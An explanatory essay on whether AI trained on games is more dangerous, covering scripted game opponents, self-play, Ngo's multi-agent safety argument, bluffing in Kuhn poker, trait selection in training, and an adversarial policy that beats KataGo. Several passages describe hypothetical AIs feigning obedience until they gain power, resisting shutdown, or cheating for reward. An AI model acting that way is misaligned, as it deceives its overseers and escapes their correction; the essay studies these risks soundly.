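# Are AI systems trained on games more dangerous than AI trained on other tasks?

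## What "game AI" means and what is in dispute

Game AI is a loose name for software that plays games or controls the characters in them. It is almost as old as the computer. Christopher Strachey wrote a draughts program for the University of Manchester's Ferranti Mark 1 in 1951. In 1952, Alan Turing found that the same model of computer could not run his chess program, and he carried out its instructions by hand, taking about half an hour a move (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human Go players, by four games to one.

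Games suit AI research because they have fixed rules and results that are easy to score. Many also reward players for defeating an opponent, and some for bluffing or seizing resources first, so people worry that a system trained on games may be more dangerous than one trained on other tasks. Whether that worry is reasonable depends a good deal on which software is meant, because "game AI" can refer to the code that controls monsters in a video game, a program that has learned to win at chess, or a general model whose training included some games.

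### Scripted opponents

A scripted opponent is a computer-controlled character in a commercial game that follows rules written by its designers. It does not learn, and no reward shapes its behaviour. Its designers are not trying to make it win. In Computing's *Video games, not killer robots, might hold the future of AI*, Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Falmouth University, explains that such a character cannot be so good that it beats the player every time, or so bad that it is no fun to play against.

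The computer scientist Julian Togelius points out that the fantasy game Elden Ring can by default read and write files on the player's hard drive and communicate over the internet (Togelius (2023), in *Is Elden Ring an existential risk to humanity?*). The game program as a whole has that access, but the rules for its monsters only choose among movements and attacks. Togelius offers the example as a joke at the expense of people who fear AI, but it also illustrates that access does no harm until something in the software uses it.

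### How a program learns from play

The other kinds of game AI do learn, mostly by reinforcement learning (RL), a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. A program that learns noughts and crosses by playing against itself is a simple example.

The program keeps a table with one number for every position on the board. Each number is an estimate of how the game will end, seen from X's side: +1 if X wins, −1 if O wins, 0 for a draw. Those final scores are the reward, and apart from the rules they are all that the designer supplies. Every other entry starts at 0. On X's turn the program moves to the position with the highest number, and on O's turn to the one with the lowest, except that it makes about one move in ten at random, so as to come across lines of play it would otherwise miss. After each move that it did not pick at random, it adjusts the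 number for the position it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the earlier position, s′ is the later one, V is the number in the table, and α is a small step, say 0.1. Suppose X completes a row. The final position is worth +1, so the entry for the position before it rises from 0 to 0.1, and the next time the same thing happens it rises to 0.19. O prefers low numbers, so as the entry rises, it starts to avoid that position by blocking X, even though no programmer wrote a rule about blocking.

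The resulting rule for which square to play in each position is the program's policy. In large systems the policy is usually a neural network. This kind of training, in which a system plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, is called self-play. Its advantage is that the opponent improves as fast as the learner. Noughts and crosses is also a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, so helping the opponent is never rewarded. In other games, players gain by working together. Plaat lists the card game bridge and the negotiation game Diplomacy among these.

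Much of the argument about danger depends on the difference between a capability, which is what a system can do, and a disposition, which is what it tends to do when it has a choice. The trained program can set up two threats at once, which is a capability. It also shows a disposition, though a very modest one, by taking a win whenever one is open, even against a six-year-old beginner, although the rules allow a gentler move.

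Transfer is when something learned in one setting carries over to another. The noughts-and-crosses program shows none. Its table contains no positions from a four-by-four board, for example.

### Systems that learn to win one game

A table works for noughts and crosses because there are fewer than 20,000 ways to fill nine squares. Plaat puts the number of positions at about 10^47 for chess and 10^170 for Go. For games this large, researchers replace the table with a neural network, whose adjustable weights give an estimate even for positions that never came up in training.

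The standard case is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained from random play with no knowledge beyond the rules. Its network takes in a board position and gives out a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. A search through possible continuations, guided by those numbers, then picks the move. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training, and the finished version did not lose one of the hundred games the two played. Training adjusts the network so as to make this quantity small:

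l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the difference between the network's prediction, v, and the actual result of the game, z (−1, 0 or +1). The second penalises move probabilities p that differ from π, the probabilities produced by the search. The last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large. Everything in the formula concerns the board or the network itself. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and each instance can only make moves in its own game.

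AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, has a narrow reach, though it looks more worrying at first sight. It plays StarCraft II, a war game in which players mine resources, build armies and fight in real time with only a partial view of the map. It learned first by imitating human games and then by playing against versions of itself. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* places it above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. According to Kahn (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2*, DeepMind trained separate agents for each of the game's three races and capped the number of actions the software could take in five seconds.

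The AlphaStar researchers say their learning methods could in principle apply to other complex domains. But the dispute is about trained systems, and a method that works in many domains does not necessarily produce a system that does.

### General models with some game training

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using enormous amounts of it, and then train it further. RL plays a large part in this later training, as Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* notes of chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tasks are often math problems or programming exercises, whose answers a computer can check. Some researchers have recently added games.

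*SPIRAL* (2025) had language models play text-based zero-sum games against copies of themselves. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had other language models write new games, producing 29 families based on three patterns: placing marks on a grid, betting with hidden information, and negotiating over resources. They mainly trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, first on records of a larger model's play and then through play against itself for a reward of +1, 0 or −1. Its average score on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5 to 64.9. *GlyphBench* (2026) offers puzzles and arcade games in text form for similar training.

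The reward here is the same three numbers as in noughts and crosses, but this network does more than play a game. The weights that self-play adjusts also produce the model's answers to questions and its computer code. The same weights will produce its actions in any system a developer connects it to, such as email or a company's servers.

For this dispute, a game-trained system is an AI whose behaviour was shaped partly by rewards for how it played one or more games, whether or not it also trained on other things. AlphaZero and the model that Li and colleagues trained both qualify, but a scripted opponent does not. Playing a game is not enough to qualify. In a 2026 Google DeepMind experiment, four agents running on the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon finished the building and survival game Minecraft in 27 hours by writing 2,783 small programs inside an isolated environment. Playtech's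 *Patru agenți AI au terminat Minecraft în 27 de ore* contrasts them with DeepMind's earlier systems for Go and StarCraft, each of which the company had trained for a single game. The Minecraft agents would count as game-trained only if games were among the tasks that shaped Gemini.

### The disputed claim

Comparing systems that differ in access or capability can give a misleading answer about the effect of training on games. A chess program is safer than a coding agent that holds a company's passwords because it has less access. A model that scores 64.9 on reasoning tests can probably do more damage than a version of the same model that scores 45.5 because it is more capable, but training on mathematics might have produced the same improvement.

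The disputed claim is therefore comparative. Take two systems with equal capability and equal access, one trained on games and the other on some different task such as writing software. Is the game-trained one more likely to cause serious harm outside the game? The distinctive risk of games is whatever extra danger remains after this matching:

distinctive risk = P(harm | game training, C, A) − P(harm | other training, C, A)

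where P stands for probability, C for a given level of capability and A for a given degree of access. Something close to the right experiment already exists, though for a different purpose. Starting from the same model, with the same teacher and the same budget, Li and colleagues trained one version on games and another on reasoning material without games. The two scored 62.5 and 60.8, so they were not far apart in capability. A study of distinctive risk could keep that design and measure how often each version lies when a lie would pay.

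For game training to be the source of a harm, three things have to go right, or rather wrong. The system must acquire a bad disposition in the game. The disposition must transfer to settings outside it. And the system must be in a position to act on it there. Since each link presupposes the one before, the probabilities multiply:

P(harm by this route) = P(acquired) × P(transfers, if acquired) × P(can act, if both)

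No step of the argument holds for the noughts-and-crosses program. Its tendency to play for a win isn't bad, its table is useless on any other board, and it can only name a square. A language model that has learned to bluff for reward and now handles somebody's email can clearly act outside the game. For that model, the open questions are whether bluffing in a game amounts to a disposition to deceive, and whether that disposition affects how it handles the email.

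Even if all three links hold, game training may be no more dangerous than other kinds of training, because the links may hold equally well for those. As an invented example, if game training gave a system a bad disposition one time in ten, the disposition transferred half the time, and the system could act on it one time in five, the risk would be 1%. If training on programming tasks gave the same three figures, the distinctive risk of games would be zero, though a 1% chance of serious harm would still be a concern. If games doubled the first figure, the risk would be 2% and the distinctive risk 1%, but the difference would vanish if habits from games also transferred half as often. One stronger link is therefore enough to make games more dangerous, provided the other two are no weaker. But each link needs its own comparison with other tasks, and a link that is equally strong for all of them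 adds nothing to the case against games.

If we assume two systems have equal access, they can differ only in how they use it, for instance in how readily they probe the limits of a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside. In practice, access is rarely equal. A finding that game systems stay inside their games would be reassuring about those systems as people now use them, but it would be only weak evidence about what game training does to a model with wider access.

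Some people fear that competitive games instil bad dispositions in AI systems, such as deceiving rivals and seizing resources, and that a capable system will keep them when it is used for other work. Others think game AI is harmless because its goals don't extend beyond the game. Togelius, who sees no credible existential threat from AI of any kind, calls AlphaGo's objective "very constrained and far from the real world". A third view is that the danger depends on what training rewards rather than on whether the task is a game, so any task that rewards deceit will teach it, whether the task is playing Diplomacy or fixing a faulty program.

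## The case that competitive games instil dangerous dispositions

AI researcher Richard Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* (2020) makes the fullest argument that competition could instil bad dispositions in AI. Its concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the mental work that people do, rather than chess programs. In Ngo's scenario, developers would put many learning agents in a large simulated world, let them compete and cooperate there for a very long time, and then briefly retrain them for real jobs. Ngo has to explain why such agents would pick up habits that nobody rewarded, and why the retraining would fail to remove them.

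### How opponents set the lessons

A learner makes the best progress on tasks slightly beyond its present ability, so it needs a curriculum, a series of tasks that get harder as it improves. Ngo thought that a curriculum rich enough to produce AGI might be very hard to design, and that researchers would therefore try to automate the design process. Self-play already does this for games like Go.

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) explains the effect with a one-player version of Go. The player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a learner that has found it has nothing left to learn. When a second player with white stones joins, this solution stops working, and every improvement by one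 player changes the problem the other has to solve. Leibo and colleagues named the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

The noughts-and-crosses program had a short sequence of strategies to learn, from completing a row to blocking to making two threats at once. The sequence ended there because good play by both sides gives a draw. In Go, the sequence is much longer. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, rediscovered several standard patterns of human expert play and later dropped some of them in favour of new variations.

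An autocurriculum can also cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, if a population mostly plays rock, its opponents learn to play paper, which makes scissors the best choice, which brings back rock. Complicated games can cycle too if a system loses the ability to beat its earlier selves, so successful self-play programs usually train against many old versions as well as the latest one. In all these cases, the designer writes the rules and the reward, but the other players largely determine what there is to learn.

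### From virtual food to feigned obedience

Ngo describes a group of agents rewarded for gathering virtual food. The designers do not care about the food itself. They chose this reward because it makes the agents compete, and to gather more food, an agent may have to work out the physics of its world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. The designers want the agents to learn these skills, which the reward function does not specify. Ngo expects most of the agents' behaviour to depend rather little on the reward, since they would still have rivals if they were rewarded for gaining territory instead.

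Ngo thinks motivations could arise in the same way. Knowing how to dig for roots helps only in some parts of the simulated world, but resources and allies help almost everywhere. Training therefore reinforces gathering resources and building coalitions across many situations, until the agent pursues them for their own sake. Ngo calls these core motivations. Designers could try to penalise such behaviour, but he doubts that they would know what to penalise, because the simulated tasks exist only to train the agents and it is hard to say how much simulated food is too much to hoard.

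*Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model that lends some support to the idea that varied training favours habits that work in every task. In the model, a system can learn what works in each task, or it can reason about how to obtain reward, which works in all of them. With enough variety in training, reasoning about reward comes to dominate even if it was very rare at the start. However, the tasks in the model need not be games.

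Ngo compares an AGI's move from training to real work with human history. Evolution gave people general skills such as abstraction, long-term memory and an understanding of other minds. It never selected them for accountancy, but a person with those skills can learn it in a few years. An AGI with good general skills would likewise need only a little extra training, known as fine-tuning, to do a job. But a few years of accountancy leave a person's basic drives much as they were, and fine-tuning might also leave an AGI's drives largely unchanged.

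Suppose an agent that already has a core motivation to amass resources is trained to be the chief executive of a company, and its trainers reward it for not hoarding resources for itself. The agent might lose the motivation, or it might keep it and work out that the best way to amass resources in the long run is to act as an obedient executive until it has more power. In both cases it looks like a good chief executive during training. Ngo considers the pretence more likely because it takes only one additional inference, whereas losing the motivation means undoing something that a very long period of training has strengthened.

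This differs from a better-known argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about convergent instrumental goals. Bostrom starts from an agent that already has a goal, and points out that resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a capable agent will probably seek them. Researchers have since proved a version of this as a theorem about power-seeking. Ngo's argument is about how training gives an agent its goals. An AI that runs a library and wants money only to buy books will lose interest in money once the shelves are full. But if it learned to want resources for their own sake while training in a competitive world, it will keep raising funds.

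In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), Ngo finds it plausible that humans developed deception, manipulation and hunger for power because they competed with each other, and that an AGI trained to answer questions, or to do other limited tasks, would be safer and less goal-directed. This would make the risk distinctive to competitive training, compared with those limited tasks. Ngo did not put this forward with much confidence, and said that he did not believe all eight claims were true as stated. The earlier *Multi-agent safety* opens with a note that a complex environment could have the same effect as opponents, even for an agent training alone. If so, the danger comes from long training in a complex environment, whether or not it includes rivals.

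### Selection among competitors

Ngo's account of how a useful habit becomes part of an agent resembles natural selection. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) compare AI training to evolution directly. They find it plausible that evolution selected for vengefulness, aggression, dishonesty and spite in humans, and argue that training could select for the same traits in AI systems if it scores the systems on how well they do relative to one another.

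Rewarding agents for their rank can train them to harm rivals at their own expense. Suppose an agent can spend 1 coin to destroy 3 of a rival's. Training discourages this if the agent's reward is the number of coins it holds, because the act lowers that reward by 1, but encourages it if the reward is the agent's lead over the rival, which grows by 2. Zero-sum games always reward this kind of spite.

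Biologists describe how a trait spreads under selection with a formula called the Price equation. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that it also describes the RL training of language models. Let s be a score for how strongly an output shows some trait, T the average of that score over everything the model produces, and ω the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of a given output. For traits that can be read off the output itself, the change in the average is

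ΔT = Cov(ω, s) = E[ωs] − E[ω] E[s]

where E means the average, and Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Take an agent that hoards in 20% of its games and tends to win those games. One training step makes each hoarding game 20% more probable and every other game 5% less probable. The average of ω is then 1, the covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, and hoarding rises from 20% of games to 24%. The reward said nothing about hoarding. Hoarding need not even have caused the wins, as long as it went along with them.

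Soubki and colleagues tested the idea by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint about the answer, and the model earned reward only for being correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. When they were right only 10% or 25% of the time (25% is chance with four options), wrong hints had almost no effect. So training can strengthen a trait that nobody set out to reward, as Ngo's argument requires. But here it happened on arithmetic, with no opponent. A competitive game changes which traits go along with success. For example, lying goes along with success far more often in poker than in arithmetic.

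Selection can also act on finished systems. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies build many different systems, copy those that do well and abandon the rest. Hendrycks expects the survivors to include systems that only appear useful, that are awkward to switch off, or that gain influence over the people who use them. The systems need not intend any of this, just as a male lion that kills a rival's cubs spreads its own genes without planning to.

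The competitors in this argument are mainly companies and armies, which face the same pressure to adopt effective AI whether it was trained on games or on other tasks. If Hendrycks is right, AI in general is more dangerous than it seems, but the added risk from training on games is no higher.

### A bluff that nobody asked for

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn described in 1950, is small enough to show exactly how a reward for winning produces deceptive play. Two players use a three-card pack of jack, queen and king. Each puts 1 chip (the ante) in the pot and receives one card. The first player either bets 1 more chip or checks (passes). If the first player checks, the second player can bet or also check. If both check, the higher card wins the pot. A player who faces a bet can call by matching it, in which case the higher card wins, or fold and give up the pot.

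Suppose the first player has checked and the second player holds the jack. The jack is the lowest card, so the second player can win only if it bets and the first player folds. It makes this bluff with probability b. With the king, the second player always bets, because it cannot lose. With the queen, it gains nothing by betting, because a jack would fold and a king would call.

Now take the first player's side, holding the queen and facing a bet. Before the bet, the second player was equally likely to have the jack or the king. The jack produces a bet with probability b and the king with probability 1. Calling wins 2 chips from a jack, the ante and the bet, and loses 2 to a king. Folding loses the 1-chip ante in both cases. Weighting each result by how often it comes up gives

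calling: 2b − 2

folding: −b − 1

If calling is better, the first player should call every time with the queen. Every bluff then fails, and the second player should stop bluffing. If folding is better, the first player should fold every time. Bluffing then pays, even allowing for the times when the first player turns out to have the king, and the second player should bluff with every jack. Play can settle only where calling and folding are worth the same:

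2b − 2 = −1 − b, so 3b = 1 and b = 1/3

The second player must therefore bluff with the jack one time in three. Working through the six possible deals shows that, against the best opposition, a second player who bluffs at this rate and plays well otherwise wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, while one who never bluffs loses the same amount.

The back-and-forth between calling and bluffing is a small autocurriculum. Leibo and colleagues expect an autocurriculum in a game with few strategies to approach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In Kuhn poker, every Nash equilibrium includes the one-in-three bluff. A designer who supplies only the rules and a reward for winning chips should therefore expect a well-trained program to bluff.

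It is less clear whether that amounts to a disposition to deceive. Judged by behaviour alone, it does, because the program regularly chooses to bet as if it held a card that it does not hold. But both players know that the rules allow this, and the optimal bluff does not leave a competent opponent with a false belief. A first player who holds the queen, knows the strategy and sees a bet will correctly conclude that there is a 3/4 chance of a king and a 1/4 chance of a jack. The bluff only hides which card the program holds, whereas a lie to a customer about a bank balance works only if the customer believes it.

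Whether a simple program that plays Kuhn poker has a disposition to deceive is mostly a question of terminology. Its full strategy for both seats is a list of 12 probabilities, none of which applies to anything outside the game. The question becomes serious for a language model that learns the same game, because different motives would produce the same bets. The model might have learned to bluff in games whose rules allow it, or to mislead anyone whenever that helps it achieve a goal. Both dispositions earn the same number of chips, so researchers cannot tell from the score which one the model has learned. They lead to different behaviour only when the model does something else, such as answering a customer's email.

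### How well the premises hold up

Ngo's argument applies to agents trained in a competitive world rich enough to produce general intelligence, and the famous game systems were not trained in one. He acknowledges in a footnote that agents trained on Go and StarCraft do very well at those tasks without seeming to have very general cognitive skills. He cites this as evidence that a curriculum for AGI is hard to design, but it also limits how far his argument applies to such agents. In two-player Go, there are no allies to recruit and nothing to stockpile. AlphaStar does mine resources, but its goals cannot extend to resources outside StarCraft.

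A commenter on the essay raised a more general objection. Ngo, who calls the proposals in his series *Shaping safer goals* "speculative brainstorming", had suggested putting simulated humans into the training world and rewarding agents for obeying them, especially when an instruction went against what the agents already wanted. The commenter answered that an agent already bent on gathering resources might learn that obedience is a good way to get them. This is the problem of inner alignment, which means making sure that a system acquires the goal its training was meant to instil. The commenter did not think the problem was unique to Ngo's proposal. Ngo agreed that it was a concern, but hoped it would help to start training obedience early, perhaps 20% of the way through instead of 99%.

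If the objection is right that any kind of training can leave a system with a goal that it conceals, a model trained on programming could feign obedience as easily as one trained on games. Training on games would then be more dangerous only if it made a bad motivation more likely to arise. Ngo has a reason to think it would, because rivals create many situations in which hoarding and deceit are rewarded.

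Multi-player games can also reward honesty. A commenter on *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* pointed out that human honesty arose among competing humans too. Another commenter replied that it arose because groups had ways to punish lying, and that nothing similar may hold between an AI and the people it deals with. Leibo and colleagues give some support to the first view, because they count problems of cooperation, along with competition, as a source of autocurricula. On a shared pasture, for example, each herder gains by grazing more animals even though everyone loses if the grass runs out. In one simulation of a shared resource, some agents learned to punish those that took too much. Two-player zero-sum games can't teach such lessons, so it makes little sense to treat all multi-player games as equally likely to instil dangerous dispositions.

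The biggest change since 2020 is the order of training. Ngo imagined a very long period of competition followed by a short period of useful work. Today's general models learn from text first and from games later, if at all. Ngo noted that the language model GPT-3 came closer to his picture than other AI of the time, though he was unsure whether it made sense to speak of its motivations.

If, as he assumed, early training is hard to dislodge, then reversing the order means that the model should keep what it learned from text, and later training on games should change little, as he expected of a short retraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of early training can last. They trained language models from scratch and gave one of them extra synthetic documents, about 1% of its training text, in which AIs behave well when the stakes are high.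 They then asked the models to choose between a safe action and a tempting harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. An ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents did so 9% of the time. After both had gone through the same later training as assistants, and with a prompt reminding them to behave well, the figures were 34% and 9%.

Bad lessons lasted less well in the same experiment. A model that had read extra documents about misbehaving AIs chose the harmful action 51% of the time at first, but after later training it did so less often than the ordinary model. This counts against Ngo's concern, which depends on bad early lessons surviving. But Tice and colleagues found that adding such documents in some other ways did cause a lasting increase in harmful choices.

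The later training in that study involved no RL. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a model about the size of the company's o4-mini on documents from the same collection, and then trained it with RL on mathematics, programming and question answering. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, models that had read about good AIs still answered differently from models that had read about bad ones. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, the models did not differ consistently. Heavy RL can apparently remove much of the effect of earlier training, at least when that training was fairly limited. A few games at the end of training would therefore probably do little to change the dispositions a model had learned from text, but a long course of self-play might change them substantially.

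Text can also affect which motive a game strengthens. Geodesic Research's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) treats a model's possible motives as options, each with a probability π and a reward r. Each training step changes an option's score by

π (r − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward, and options with higher scores become more probable. Suppose the motive "bluff only where the rules allow it" starts with probability 0.2 and "mislead whenever it pays" with 0.1. Both win, for a reward of 1. Incompetent play takes up the remaining 0.7 and earns nothing, so the average reward is 0.3. The rule-abiding motive gains 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the deceitful one only 0.07. After one step of this size the first is about 2.15 times as probable as the second, up from twice, and its lead keeps growing. Swap the starting probabilities and deceit pulls ahead in just the same way,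 with identical results in the game.

A model's initial inclinations matter less when one strategy earns more reward than another. In another of Geodesic's examples, an honest approach solves 80% of tasks and cheating always works. A model with little initial inclination to cheat learns the honest approach first, but switches to cheating after enough further training. By the same reasoning, first training a model to have good values would not stop it from bluffing at poker, where bluffing wins more chips. That earlier training might still determine whether the model bluffs like an honest card player or like a swindler. Geodesic stresses that its toy models do not prove that language models behave this way.

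Some evidence does come from real language models, though. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), researchers began with a model that held a mixture of two policies, Alice and Bob. When they rewarded correct answers on Bob's set of questions, accuracy rose on that set and fell to zero on Alice's, although both sets contained the same underlying questions. The researchers concluded that training had selected one policy over the other and that the model had not lost its knowledge. Hammond and colleagues describe a related experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which successful strategies passed from one generation of AI agents to the next in a game where cooperation helps everyone but each player has an incentive to be selfish. Under the same selection pressure, populations of Claude kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, while those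 of GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those of Gemini often fell below 60%.

Games might still instil dangerous dispositions in a model that has learned from text first. Soubki and colleagues trained such a model on 1,600 arithmetic questions, and 100 training steps were enough to make it follow almost any wrong hint. Brief training late in the process can evidently instil a disposition if it reliably rewards that disposition. Learning from text first may even speed this up. Ngo's simulated agents would have had to invent deception, but a language model has already read many examples of it, so training on a game only has to make it more frequent.

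The remaining worry is narrower than Ngo's. If a general model gets much of its later training from games in which players hide information or earn reward for finishing ahead of others, it might become more deceitful, or more inclined to harm rivals, than if it had received the same amount of training on tasks without opponents. Hammond and colleagues ask whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict, and whether any effect persists after fine-tuning. In 2025 they described such questions as "largely unanswered".

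## The case that game AI is shallow, confined and built to lose

The worry that remains from Ngo's argument is about general models that get much of their later training from games. Most game AI, by contrast, consists of scripted opponents, such as the guards, monsters and rival drivers in commercial games. Sceptics start from this software, then argue that even systems that learn from games are shallower than their results suggest, and that neither the scripted systems nor the learning ones have any purpose outside the game.

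### How a guard chooses its next action

The most common way to program a game character is as a finite state machine. The character has a fixed list of behaviours, called states, and exactly one of them is active at a time. The ghosts in Pac-Man work like this, as O'Reilly's *Finite State Machines* explains. They roam, chase the player or run away, and eating a power pill can switch them from chasing to running. Michael Dawe and colleagues, in a chapter of Rabin's *Game AI Pro 360*, describe a castle guard with four states:

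| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | The guard hears a noise | Investigate |
| Investigate | Some time passes | Patrol |
| Patrol or Investigate | The guard sees an enemy | Attack |
| Attack | The guard's health drops too low | Flee |
| Attack | The guard defeats the enemy | Patrol |

At each update, the program checks the rules for the current state and applies the first one whose condition is true. If no condition is true, the guard carries on as before. It may shout "There he is, get him!" as it attacks because that line of dialogue is attached to the attack state.

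State machines get unwieldy as characters respond to more things. Laird and Jamin point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Computer Games*, a University of Michigan lecture, that each new yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. A character that responds to three facts (whether it sees an enemy, whether it hears a sound and whether it is low on health) can need 2³ = 8 states, plus one for coming back to life.

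Many developers therefore use behaviour trees, which arrange tests and actions in order of priority. Champandard and Dunstan, in *The Behavior Tree Starter Kit*, give the complete tree for a robot guard that hunts the player. It has three branches:

1. If the player is visible, fire three times if the player is in range, and otherwise move closer.
2. If there is a suspected location for the player, go there and look around.
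3. Go to a random position and look around.

The program tries the branches from the top and uses the first that works. Many games do this about five times a second. Suppose the guard is shooting at a player who then ducks through a doorway. At the next update the visibility test fails, so the program tries the second branch and sends the guard to the spot where it last saw the player. If the door has closed and there is no other way through, that action fails too, and the guard wanders off to a random position. A player might think the guard had become afraid or was planning an ambush.

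The tree contains three tests and five different actions. It doesn't record who won, so the guard follows the same rules in its thousandth game as in its first and can't develop a habit of lying or hoarding. A designer could write a rule for a feigned retreat, but the guard would feign retreats exactly when the rule's conditions were met.

### Losing on purpose

Designers also make these characters worse than they could be. Laird and Jamin pass on eleven "ways to be stupid" from the game developer Lars Lidén, based on the principle that the player is supposed to win. An enemy should miss with its first shot and never shoot as soon as it sees the player. It should make a noise before attacking from behind. When a dozen enemies surround the player, only a couple should attack while the others look busy reloading. Lidén also recommends attacking hard until the player is nearly dead, then easing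 off to give the player a sense of achievement. In the shooting game Half-Life, enemies' shots could spread by as much as 40 degrees.

The original Warcraft, a 1994 strategy game, did something similar with whole armies. The program waited a fixed time, then created enemy units just outside the player's field of view until the player's defences were close to collapse. It then stopped, and the player defeated the remaining units and won a battle that had seemed nearly hopeless. Dill (2013), in *What is Game AI?*, confirmed this account with Bob Fitch, who led AI work on strategy games at Blizzard, the company that made Warcraft.

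Players can also fool enemies in the Halo series. *In-Depth* (Kumar, 2008) reports a talk by Damian Isla of Bungie, the studio that made the games. Each enemy keeps its own record of where its target is, and the record can be wrong. If the player sneaks away, the enemy still acts as if the player were at the last known position, and the player can attack from the side. Isla called these good mistakes, in contrast to bad ones such as walking into walls. The designers intended the player to deceive the AI, rather than the reverse.

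Racing games often adjust their difficulty by "rubber-banding", which keeps the cars together as if elastic joined them. A simple version sets a rival car's speed to

v = v₀ (1 + kd)

where v₀ is its normal speed, d is how many metres it is behind the player (negative if it is ahead) and k is a small constant. If k is 0.001, a car 50 metres behind goes 5% faster than normal, and a car 50 metres ahead goes 5% slower. The car is responding to the player, but it isn't learning, since the same formula applies in the next race whoever wins this one. Laird and Jamin warn that players who notice such a rule will exploit it, for example by driving slowly until the end of the race.

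"Built to lose" is a slight simplification, because designers sometimes have to help their computer opponents. Soren Johnson, a designer of Civilization IV, wrote in Game Developer's *GD Column 7* (2009) that a computer opponent facing the same problems as the player often can't compete without cheating. The Civilization games give computer-run nations discounts on units, buildings and technology at higher difficulty levels, and penalties at the lowest levels. In Civilization III, these nations traded technology so freely that players suspected them of colluding against humans. For the next game, the designers severely limited the nations' ability to trade with each other.

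Johnson (2008), announcing a conference talk on the Civilization series, distinguished "good" AI, which is a real opponent, from "fun" AI, which extends the game's design, and asked whether designers even want the AI to win. In Designer Notes' *Playing to Lose*, he places Civilization between the two. Dill argues that game AI exists only to give the player a particular experience, which could be a fair fight, a narrow escape or a frightening chase, and that the computer's score matters only as a means to that experience.

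This is also why commercial games made little use of machine learning when Dill was writing. Designers describe what they want in words like "exciting", which are hard to turn into a reward, and they want to be able to adjust a character by hand. An opponent that has learned to win may be very strong but not fun to play against.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

Sony AI's Gran Turismo Sophy, an RL system for the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo, had to be both strong and fair. Peter Wurman and colleagues reported in Nature in 2022 that it had beaten four of the world's best players in a head-to-head competition.

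Motor racing has rules of sportsmanship that nobody has written down exactly, and when two cars collide, officials decide afterwards who was to blame. A system rewarded only for getting round the track quickly may learn to shove a rival aside whenever that gains ground. Wurman and colleagues therefore added penalties for collisions to the reward.

The size of such a penalty is hard to choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shove gains the car 30 points. A penalty of 20 still leaves a gain of 10, so training will encourage shoving. A penalty of 50 turns the gain into a loss of 20. But with a penalty of 500 for any contact, the car might learn to brake whenever a rival came near, and human drivers could then force it out of the way.

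Sony later put a version of Sophy into Gran Turismo 7 for ordinary customers to race against. Sophy therefore falls between a scripted opponent and a system like AlphaZero. Sceptics can reasonably cite it as a case where commercial pressure favours good behaviour, because few people will pay for a game in which opponents ram them off the road. But Sophy learned to drive well by being rewarded for success, and its fair driving depended on additional terms in the reward. A rubber-banded car needs no such terms, because nothing rewards it for ramming other cars.

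### A blind spot in superhuman play

Evidence that systems trained purely to win are shallow has to come from how they play. The best evidence comes from KataGo, a Go program that learns through self-play much as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose it for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because it was the strongest publicly available program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

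The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. KataGo did not learn during this training. The adversary could feed any position into KataGo's neural network and see the output, but it had no access to the network's weights. When it searched through possible continuations, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary would have learned little from losing badly to a strong opponent, so it started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

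The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

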